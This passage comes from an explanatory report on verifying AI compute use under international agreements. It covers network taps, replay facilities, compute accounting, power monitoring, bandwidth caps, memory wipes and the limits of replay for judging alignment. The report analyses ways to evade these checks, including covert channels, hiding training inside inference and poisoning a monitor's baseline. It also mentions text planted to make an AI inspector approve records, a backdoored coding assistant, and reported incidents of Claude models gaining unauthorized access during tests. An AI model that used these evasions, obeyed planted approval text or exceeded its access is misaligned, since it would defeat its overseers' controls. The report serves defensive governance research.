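2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It doesn't interpret the contents or look for the point where one message ends and the next begins.
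3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive identical copies. Both sides store them and note when they arrived. The tap adds no times of its own, because it could hide a message in their last digits.
4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The prover stores the traffic and writes an index, called a manifest, that lists which hashes belong to which request.

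The verifier now holds a list of hashes and knows nothing about the contract. Months later, it may happen to choose this request for an audit:

6. The verifier sends its random selection of hashes over a one-way link to an isolated facility inside the prover's data center.
7. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the recorded conditions of the run, such as the chip type and batch size.
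8. The facility contains separate machines that the prover and the verifier each trust. Each machine hashes the traffic, puts the request and answer back together, and checks them against the manifest.
9. Each machine replays the computation.
10. Each machine screens the result. Was this inference or training? Was the model on the approved list? Was the use a forbidden one?
11. The machines compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases the result to both sides. When all is well, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that the verifier asked about. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

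The contract never leaves the building. Because the prover keeps its records, the verifier can screen them again later with better software. A prover that wants to disguise a violation therefore has to guess what future software will be able to detect.

Screening for forbidden uses is the weakest step. A machine can check whether a model is on the approved list by comparing hashes, but deciding whether an answer helped someone plan a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya considers the covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The replay will match in that case, so only the screening can detect the violation.

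Cankaya suggests that AI models could act as inspectors. In one demonstration, an inspector based on Claude used measurements such as power and temperature to distinguish training from inference. That is much easier than judging what a conversation is for. A prover could also plant text in its records that instructs the inspecting model to approve them. Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an open research question.

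### Inside the tap

Cankaya and colleagues describe a version of the tap for a whole data center. They place it just after the point where the operator decrypts internet traffic, so the tap hashes readable text. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposes a similar boundary around a cluster, called a digital perimeter.

Hashing alone would leave the prover many ways to send hidden messages. Every network packet starts with a header, and the sending computer chooses some of the numbers in it, such as the port number. A prover could encode a message in the header numbers it chooses, and replaying the model would not reveal it. The tap therefore overwrites these numbers with random values that neither side controls, because fixed values would make it easy for attackers to hijack the connections.

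The tap gets its random values from a coin-flip protocol. A device from each side commits to a secret string of bits, and then both reveal their strings. The tap combines the strings with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's string is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before it saw the other's string. The devices prepare these values in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

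The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the tap collects packets for, say, 10 milliseconds and then releases them on a fixed schedule. On a fast cable, up to 625,000 packets can fit into one window, so the number of packets could still encode about 19 bits. Their order could encode far more. Ten packets from different connections can leave in about 3.6 million orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues give every connection a fixed number of packets per window and a fixed place in the order. The prover can then send signals only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower.

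The prover has the opposite worry, that the verifier's hashing device might send secrets along with the hashes. The prover therefore receives a copy of everything on that fiber through a splitter. A basic splitter is two glass fibers fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The prover also controls a device that converts the light signal to an electrical one and back, which removes any message hidden in the properties of the light. The verifier gets a copy of the signal after this step, so it can check that the prover hasn't altered the hashes.

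The largest remaining leak is the model's own text. If the verifier's replay tolerates rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that produces 2,000 tokens per GPU per second could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer of a fully occupied cluster. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day. Exact replay would close the leak in the text, so for this purpose it is worth recording batch sizes and software versions.

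The tap keeps the results of a secret computation from leaving, but it doesn't stop the computation. It also does little to keep hidden messages from coming in, since users can type what they like. The design depends on guards and other sensors to ensure that the results can't leave another way, such as by radio or through the power lines.

### Whose machine does the replay

The replay needs the model's weights and the customer's text. If only the verifier trusts the machine that runs the replay, the verifier can be sure which program is running, but the prover has reason to worry that the machine will leak the weights and text.

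How serious this is depends on the size of the secret. If shielding limits hidden signals to one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits can matter for machines that handle weights and customers' data.

If the prover alone trusts the machine, the secrets are safe, but the verifier sees only hashes of the inputs and outputs, so it can't tell which program ran. The prover could replay a training step, call it inference, and still get a perfect match.

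In 2026, researchers proposed capping the data and computing that each replay may use, a rule that would work even with this limited view. Reproducing an ordinary answer takes a fixed program, fixed weights, a text and a modest amount of computing. A text of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while training on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much data. A developer could divide the training into small steps, but each step has to start from the latest weights and optimizer averages. For a very large model, these come to 10 or 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the million-token text. Developers can compress this material, but it is still uncertain by how much. The rule would also help only against training. It can't show that an approved model wrote the answer, or that the answer was harmless.

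Even if a verifier can read the program, no general method can decide for every possible program whether it trains a model. The simplest remedy is for both sides to approve a short list of inference programs and weights beforehand. The verifier then only has to check whether the program is on the list.

Cankaya wants to avoid the choice between the two kinds of machine by using at least three, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them sit in the prover's data center and connect to the outside only through the monitored links. Optical splitters give them identical inputs, and the facility releases a result only if their outputs agree. If the verifier's machine hid a secret in its output, that output would not match the one from the prover's machine, and the facility would not release it. The same check keeps the prover from getting a false record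 approved, because the verifier's machine would produce a different output.

The machines have to come from different suppliers and run different software, or the same hidden flaw could affect them all. They must also produce identical results, so replay has to be exact here too. With approximate replay, one machine could accept a borderline record that another rejects, even if neither has been compromised.

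One-way links control what the facility receives. On the link that carries the verifier's requests, the sending end has a laser and no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor and no laser. The prover monitors the fiber for light traveling in the wrong direction.

The verifier's machine could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing at a chosen moment, which holds back the result. Cankaya proposes that the sides agree on a maximum rate of such faults and investigate any machine that exceeds it.

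A computer powerful enough to replay a large model is too complex for anyone to verify completely. Cankaya would therefore have each side use a small trusted computer to supervise an ordinary GPU server. The small computer sends the server the inputs of the recorded computation but withholds the output that the prover claims, so a compromised server can't just copy it and has to do the calculation to get a match. The small computer then compares the server's output with the claimed one.

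A single chip that both sides trust would make all this unnecessary, but Cankaya advises against waiting for one. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding or moving any circuit, and that this is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. They have built systems that measure a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only a yes or a no, and the replay facility follows the same principle.

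Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the facility, since the verifier's machines would then not have to handle the prover's data. Cankaya proposes this as an alternative plan if proofs mature. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also presents such proofs as a possible part of a toolkit for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

### Fault or cheating

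An audit in Cankaya's system can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different response. If the prover can't produce the stored traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the audit. If the replay gives a different output, the prover may have cheated or recorded the wrong settings, or a component may have malfunctioned. If the machines in the facility disagree with each other, the cause may be a fault in one of them rather than a problem with the record.

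A mismatch is the hardest replay result to judge. Cankaya cites the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when states act on ambiguous technical evidence. Inspectors can compare the number of mismatches with the usual rate of false alarms. At the rate of one in 10,000 used earlier, an audit of 3,200 honest records would produce three or more mismatches only about 0.4% of the time, so three mismatches would be good reason to investigate further.

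The inspectors could also replay neighbouring records, because a secretly modified program would probably affect many answers, whereas a flipped bit in memory may spoil only one. But every further check uses more of the prover's confidential data, and a prover will be more willing to accept this if the steps are fixed beforehand. Cankaya wants a procedure that increases disclosure gradually and always ends in a finding of either error or malice. Nobody has written one yet, and Cankaya regards doing so as partly a political problem.

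A prover might also refuse to take part in the investigation. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already presume an uncooperative state is hiding something.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The best-known plan for using these methods is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, "not a prediction". For verification, Plan A relies on network taps and replay, along with memory wipes and limits on the data that chips can exchange.

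Amodo is building a pilot of the tap-and-replay part. It combines network taps with DiFR, the approximate replay method of Karvonen and colleagues, on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Amodo has also published a status report that grades 17 pieces of engineering work that Plan A's approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source software model of such a system, quotes many of the grades. It gives the totals as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one total is wrong, but the individual grades give a clear picture:

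| Part of the system | What exists | Amodo's grade, as quoted in *Fides* |
|---|---|---|
| Replay methods | Working software, tested on open models | Active |
| Reproducible inference | Recorded conditions and special kernels work for many models | Workarounds active; a complete reproducible system not started |
| Network taps | Physical prototypes | New types of tap not started |
| Removing hidden messages from traffic | A design, a slow software simulation and related devices from earlier research | Not on track |
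| Reproducible network traffic | Early research | Not started |
| Security of the replay machines | A design | Not on track |
| Reporting results to the verifier | A design | Not on track |

A company called Ulyssean also built a prototype tap in 2025, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a report from MIRI. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap that works without any processor that both sides trust, but it has not been built. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. They argue that special hardware can reach that speed, because other researchers have already used a programmable network switch to clean packet headers that fast. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's proposed facility with machines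 from rival states has not been built either.

Most of this work has not yet been tested against an opponent who tries to defeat it. The startup Lucid Computing is running such a test on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which plays the attacker, has the final say on the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on the field, which the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a security conference. The organizers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out proving which version of a model is running as a task current methods can handle. It also describes a prototype that Roy Rinberg presented for replaying inference despite rounding differences. Many of the other approaches were not ready for large-scale use.

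David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close their data centers and check compliance by other means, such as inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen. On this view, states could sign a treaty before the tools are ready, but they would have to give up much more, so they would be less likely to sign.

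### Starting with inference

Plan A proposes to verify inference first and training later. Inference is easier to monitor because a group of chips that answers users' requests sends and receives mostly text, which a tap can easily handle. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap internal cables that carry far more data. Cankaya still counts the optical splitters for those cables among the unsolved problems and recommends starting with a demonstration limited to inference.

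The workshop report points out that verifying inference would also help companies detect tampering by insiders. Companies would therefore test and maintain at least some of the tools even without a treaty.

One reply in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests auditing finished models until training verification is ready. Such audits would test the models' behaviour but would not prove how the developers made them.

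Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference verification, the first stage. Lui doesn't call it useless or want the field to rush into training verification instead. A system that can only confirm inference could support a coordinated pause, because a pause bars the monitored chips from training. An agreement that lets training continue within limits would require inspectors to check the training itself, which Lui considers arguably more demanding.

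Lui's warning is sound, because the tools available when negotiations begin will influence what the negotiators can offer. A government might accept a limit on training but refuse a complete stop. If inspectors could verify only a stop, the talks could fail even though both sides wanted some restraint.

A developer could also get around an inference-only rule by using an approved model on monitored chips to write large amounts of training data, then training a new model on unmonitored chips. Every replay would match, because the monitored chips would have done only inference. Inspectors could look for this in the screening step, but they would have to recognize that the text was training data.

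The engineering argument for starting with inference is still strong, since nobody can yet verify a frontier training run, and a working system for verifying inference would test the taps, the replay machines and the dispute procedure. Developers could meanwhile commit to hashes of their checkpoints and training data, as in Cankaya's list of rules. Hashes take up almost no storage, and if developers also kept the data behind them, inspectors could check today's training runs once they had the tools. Without those commitments, a developer could rewrite its records before the first inspection.

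## Finding computation that was never declared

An inspector can replay every record an operator supplies and still learn nothing about work the operator left out. Suppose the chips in a data center can supply 100 units of computing time in a week. The operator declares 80 units of work, and all 80 replay correctly. For the other 20 units, the chips may have been idle, under repair or training a secret model, and the replay results would be the same. Checking a larger sample doesn't help, because the inspector can only draw from the records the operator supplies.

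Secret work can run during time the operator reports as idle, alongside declared work on the same chips, or on machines the operator never reported.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means trying to explain all of a data center's computing time. In its simplest form:

unexplained time = capacity − time needed for declared work − confirmed idle time

The number and type of chips determine the cluster's capacity. Replay can help estimate how much of that capacity the declared work needed, because the inspector can rerun a sample and time it. The operator may exaggerate this amount. If the operator says the declared work took 80 units of computation, but an efficient operator could have done it with 60, the other 20 may have been free for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency a cluster could achieve as an unsolved problem.

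Every estimate has a margin of error, which can conceal undeclared work. Suppose inspectors estimate the capacity at 100 units, give or take 2, and the declared work at 80, give or take 4, and confirm 15 units of idle time. Their best estimate of the unexplained time is then 5 units, but it could be as much as 11.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, argues that substantially slowing training without other measures would require accounting for more than 95% of the computing in declared servers. A state might keep about 5% of its computing in secret data centers anyway, so it would gain little by hiding less than that on declared machines.

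### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies also publish such accounts, regularly reporting how much computing goes to AI research, safety research, serving customers and so on. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and wants these reports to be a first step towards slowing AI development. Outside auditors would confirm that the computing they can see was used as claimed and that the company has no other computing.

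Lifland argues that even rules that don't mention computing need this kind of check. For example, a rule might require a company to wait before using a new model internally. Auditors would then have to confirm that the company wasn't running the model on any of its machines, including ones it hadn't reported.

Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how an audit could work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company logs each workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. Research entries include the code and data. Inference entries include the model, the tokens processed and a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one. The log also links jobs to each other, so an auditor can trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it.

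The company converts hours of use on different chips to a common unit and sorts the work into categories. In one example, research that improves AI capabilities takes 64% of the computing and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% goes to serving customers in ways that also feed back into training. Safeguard classifiers and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor then checks the report.

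Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. If the 6% is a share of all computing, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%.

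Two of the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most are misclassified research and the use of computing outside the company. Both can occur without anyone explicitly lying. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define, and they count the many projects that improve both safety and capabilities as capabilities research.

Replay could confirm that logged inference produced the logged transcripts, but it can't check requests whose text the company didn't keep. Cankaya argues in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that totals and percentages reveal little about compliance. That objection applies to the published figures, but less to the detailed logs behind them.

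### Recognizing work by its electric current

Logs come from the operator, so researchers have looked for evidence that the operator can't edit. Kimpson measured the current in a power cable of one H200 GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses changes in current from outside the cable. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, and the recordings totaled 23.4 hours.

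The method needs no examples of training:

1. The verifier records the current while the GPU does only permitted work, in this case prefill, decode and idling.
2. A program learns what this work looks like in windows of five seconds. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold for calling a window unusual.
3. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are unusual.

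Earlier studies trained classifiers on labelled examples of training and inference. Kimpson reports that these classifiers reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 48% and 43% for a disguise they hadn't been trained on.

Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, although less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idling. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a practical system would have to combine evidence from many chips or over longer periods.

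An alarm means only that the work didn't resemble the declared work. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU did ordinary non-AI calculations, so inspectors would still have to find out what had happened.

The monitor's weak point is its baseline, the recordings of permitted work. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms when that work runs. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the baseline, the baseline will include training, and the monitor may raise no alarm when training runs later. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the GPU.

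Kimpson recommends recording the baseline on several days with the verifier present, because a monitor using a single day's baseline flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor by running known training on the GPU. This training has to resemble the hidden work that the verifier is worried about, because the monitor that missed the hidden run still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

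A sensor could also cover a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a simulated data center. Their detector relies on synchronous training, in which many chips repeat the same step together, so their power use rises and falls at regular intervals. It found this rhythm even when the training was hidden in declared inference, and it caught most long runs within a day.

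### How much work a power meter can miss

The same three researchers reached a much less encouraging result when they asked how much computing a given amount of energy could hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead covers everything that isn't arithmetic, such as cooling and the power a chip draws when idle. But the energy per operation varies. On an A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and the data. An operator can therefore declare work that might have needed a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the energy saved for undeclared computation.

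Two limits apply to the hidden work, H, measured as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format. It has to fit within the spare energy and within the spare time. If the declared work takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, then

H ≤ h × (r₁ − r₀) / r + b

H ≤ (1 − h) × γ

where r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per operation for the declared work, r is the energy per hidden operation, b is the uncertainty about overhead, and γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden work's format. The measured energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule, b comes to about 0.26, and γ is 2. At h = 0.42, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. This is the worst case, because with less declared work the energy limit is tighter, and with more the time limit is.

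So the meter can't rule out hidden work that exceeds what the machine could do in the declared format if it did nothing else. That calculation assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. In an experiment with pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one run in each pair contained hidden work equal to as much as 0.41 of a machine's capacity.

The two studies differ in what they assume:

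| | Current monitor | Energy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this look like the declared work? | How much hidden work could there be? |
| Evidence | The changing pattern of the current | Total energy over a period |
| What the verifier knows | Recordings of permitted work on the same GPU | The amount of declared work and its number format |
| What the operator does | Hides training in five ways, without adapting to the detector | Chooses the data, clock speed, idle states and the hidden work's format to suit itself |
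| Result | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Between 0.41 and 1.16 machines of hidden work possible |

The results don't contradict each other, since the pattern of the current contains information that the total energy lacks. But the 99.9% figure comes from one GPU, three permitted workloads and an operator who didn't adapt. It shouldn't be taken as the detection rate against a state that can study the detector.

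A verifier with a power meter can lower the limit from 1.16 to about 0.34 machines by rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy, but only if it also knows the original clock speed, which no ready method provides. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues get the limit down to 0.059 by further assuming that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model calculations they measured, and that the overhead is that of a chip in use.

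### Bandwidth limits

Inspectors can also try to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile, even if they never detect it. Chips exchange far more data in a large training run than in inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the connections between server racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. It estimates from Google's traffic in 2025 that a rack of about 100 H100s needs only 20 kilobytes per second of incoming text, and it considers a cap of 100 kilobytes per second. Under that cap, sending a 10-gigabyte gradient would take about 28 hours instead of 0.025 seconds.

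Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a looser version. It divides a data center into pods, such as a rack of 72 GPUs, each with just enough chips and memory to serve a current frontier model. A device limits each pod to 125 megabytes per second in each direction, enough for images as well as text. A router sends each request to a random pod, so pods that are secretly training together can't easily pass results to one another.

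Lucid calculates the effect on training a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate for the largest current models. The weights and optimizer averages would fill the fast memory of at least 36 pods, so the training would have to run over the slow connections. Lucid estimates training would take at least 350 times as long, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 350 times, a three-month run would last about 87 years.

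The design doesn't require inspectors to see weights or users' text, and rounding differences don't matter. But operators would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools outside the pods. Lucid has not yet built or tested the system, and it produced the estimates with an AI research tool. It concedes that network taps with replay would give stronger guarantees, and that its design works less well against smaller models or entirely new ways of training.

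New training methods are a serious concern because researchers are already developing ones that need much less communication. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to limit because much of it is inference, which the limits are designed to allow. The Alignment Forum note concludes that the existing prototypes would probably not slow training much. It proposes two options that might, each combined with accounting for over 95% of the computing. One is replay accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of traffic for hidden messages, and the other is wiping memory every few minutes. The author later added that workable versions of replay and of proofs of what a server's memory contains could probably be ready on short notice.

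### Memory wipes

A secret training run has to store its changing weights somewhere. If inspectors regularly make the operator erase everything on the machines they inspect and reload only approved models, any training progress stored there is lost.

The operator also has to prove that it erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a method called proof of secure erasure, in which the operator fills the memory with data that the verifier can predict:

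1. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine uses it to calculate numbers that fill its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones.
2. The verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen places and sets a very short deadline.
3. It compares the replies with its own calculations.

If the machine had kept something else in memory, it would have to recalculate the missing numbers before the deadline. Amodo's test allowed one millisecond, in which the processor could do about 40,900 hashes, while recalculating one of the checked numbers would take at least 65,536 hashes. All devices have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data between them.

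Amodo estimates from tests on smaller machines that wiping one compute tray of a GB200 system, a recent NVIDIA server, takes about 43 minutes, excluding the disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, it could take more than 24 hours. The test disk started at its advertised speed but slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte.

These wipes take far too long to run every few minutes. One 43-minute wipe a day would take up about 3% of a machine's time, but a wipe after every hour of service would take up about 42%. Less frequent wipes work only with a tight bandwidth limit. At 100 kilobytes per second, 8.6 gigabytes can enter a rack in a day, but at Lucid's limit, 10.8 terabytes can enter, more than the weights of the frontier-sized model Lucid used as its reference.

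Amodo plans to test writing to several disks in parallel and using the GPU to calculate the data for them. It is also considering partial wipes, and data centers that keep disks separate from the compute trays. The memory that holds the wiping software has to stay unwiped, and Amodo aims to reduce it to less than a gigabyte. It also still needs a way to wipe the memory in network switches.

### Compartmentalization

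The earlier idea of capping the data and computing for each replay comes from Reuter and colleagues, in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026). They call a workload compartmentalized if its traffic can be divided into inputs and outputs that all satisfy

output = P(input), with input ≤ D and computing ≤ C

P is a fixed program with fixed weights, and D and C limit the data and computation for each output. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally meets these conditions but frontier training can't, even with algorithms designed to get around the rule.

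By the formula given earlier, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million tokens, leaving out the part of attention that compares tokens. Training takes about three times as many operations per token because of the backward pass, so training on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, three million times as many. This is in addition to the difference in data described earlier.

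The rule helps with undeclared work because it applies to all the traffic, including any the operator would rather not explain. As with the network taps, a secret computation could still run, but its results couldn't leave in the traffic. Memory wipes would be a second safeguard.

Several questions are still open. An input size limit high enough for video and long documents might also let training updates in. Nobody knows how far operators could compress the weights and optimizer averages if they divided the training into small steps. Inspectors would also need a safe way to approve new models, because each new set of weights could contain the results of secret training elsewhere.

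### Data centers that nobody has declared

All of these methods need access to the machines, or at least to their cables, so they can't be used on a data center that inspectors don't know about. To find one, inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the tracking of chips from factory to owner. Tracking chips is compute accounting on a national scale. If a country has acquired a million chips and inspectors can find only 950,000, they need an explanation for the other 50,000.

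The AI Futures Project hopes that unmonitored computing could be as little as 0.1% of the world's total, the optimistic end of its range. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports that intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. The author expects chips to be easier to count, but thinks it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its computing to secret sites.

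Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that many proposals assume frontier training needs large, easily detected clusters. Newer algorithms could let developers spread a training run over many smaller sites, so Rahman argues that regulations must be designed to detect this too.

Even a small hidden share could be enough for a large training run. If the 50,000 missing chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, reaching the reporting threshold for training runs in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Every replay at the declared data centers could still match during that time.

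## What a confirmed computation shows about alignment

Suppose an operator passes every check described so far. Inspectors have accounted for all its chips, and every answer they replay matches the record bit for bit. The inspectors know which model ran and what it wrote, but not whether it will do what its developers and overseers intend.

### From recorded answers to future conduct

Let f stand for a model with fixed weights and settings, and let x include the seed as well as the text, so that f(x) is one definite output. The argument that replay can't establish alignment has four steps:

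1. A successful replay of n records shows that f(x₁) = y₁, f(x₂) = y₂ and so on up to f(xₙ) = yₙ.
2. Alignment requires f(x) to be acceptable for every input the model may meet, including inputs that nobody has tried.
3. Two models can agree on all n recorded inputs and differ on others, so one may be aligned and the other not.
4. Both would pass the replay, so passing it doesn't establish alignment.

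Replay also leaves a gap on the recorded inputs themselves. It compares the recorded output with the model's output, not with what anyone wanted.

A coding assistant might write sound code unless a certain string appears in the file, in which case it adds a security flaw. If one request in ten million contains the string, an auditor who replays a million random requests has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. If the auditor does encounter it, the model writes the same flawed code again, so the replay still matches. A sample of a billion requests would include about 100 flawed answers, and every replay would match. To detect the flaw, someone would have to read the code and recognize it.

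An auditor who replays a model usually has its weights, which determine its output for every possible input. The auditor therefore has all the information needed to tell whether the model is aligned, but still has to work out the answer. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out whether it can. Auditors can try to learn more by testing the model, studying its activations or proving things about it, and replay helps with some of this work.

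### Tying an evaluation to the deployed model

A test result for one set of weights is useful to customers only if they get the same weights. South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, proposed a way to show this for closed models. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.) It works as follows:

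1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on a test set and proves that the weights behind this hash gave the reported answers. The proofs and the score form a certificate.
3. When a customer later gets an answer from the service, the developer can prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

South and colleagues demonstrated this on models far smaller than commercial ones. The proof systems of 2026 have brought the idea much closer to commercial models. Such proofs would expose a substituted model and, as Anthropic points out, would also counter an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user. An auditor who is allowed to hold the weights doesn't need proofs, because replaying the computation can tie users' answers to the tested weights.

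The weights are only part of what evaluators test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with general-release models such as Fable 5. Leaving them out is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but a matching hash of the weights wouldn't show whether they were present. A certificate would also have to cover the filters, the system prompt and the tools.

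An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. Ansari points out that much of an agent's capability can come from the software around the model, such as the loop itself and a lasting memory. Ansari therefore treats whoever fine-tunes a model or builds this software as a possible adversary separate from the developer. Giving a model new tools, unlike fine-tuning it, doesn't change the hash of its weights.

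Even a certificate that covers everything can leave room for many failures. By the rule given earlier, 3,000 passed tests put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For a service with a million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and users' requests are not drawn that way. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently when it is being tested.

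### Reconstructing an incident

Replay is more useful after something has gone wrong. If a trusted copy of the model doesn't reproduce the logged answer, the cause may be a serving fault like the one in Anthropic's sampling step, or an altered log. If it does, the investigator can stop looking for a server fault and ask why the model gave that answer.

An agent's tokens are not enough for this, because much of what it reads comes from outside the model. The investigator also needs these records:

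| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Tool replies, word for word | The agent sees different search results and takes another path |
| Files and databases at the start, and any changes that others made during the run | A command that originally failed now succeeds |
| Clock readings, time limits and the order in which parallel replies arrived | The agent makes a choice that depends on the date, or reads the replies in another order |
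| Random choices in the tools and the agent program, besides the sampling seed | A program that tests randomly chosen cases reports another result |
| The agent program, including its rule for shortening long conversations | The model receives a different text at some step |
| Permissions and network connections | The investigator can't tell whether an action reached a real system |
| Messages and approvals from people and other agents | The investigator can't tell who authorized an action |

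Suppose an agent's job is to delete log files more than 30 days old. On November 30, it reads the clock and deletes all log files from before October 31. If an investigator reruns it on December 5 with a live clock, it will delete those from before November 5. If the investigator gives it the saved clock reading instead, it will use the October 31 cutoff again.

Programmers debug ordinary software this way. Mozilla's rr, for example, records the results a program gets from the operating system and feeds them back on later runs. An investigator can do the same with an agent's tool replies. The replay should run without a network connection, or the agent might send the same emails twice.

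Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. A perfect replay would reproduce this false description along with Claude's actions. An investigator would have to look at the addresses and connections in the network record to learn that the targets were real.

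Finding the incidents was also hard. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three cases. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Replay would not have shortened the search, because it only checks that a record matches the model's computation, and an accurate record of an intrusion would pass.

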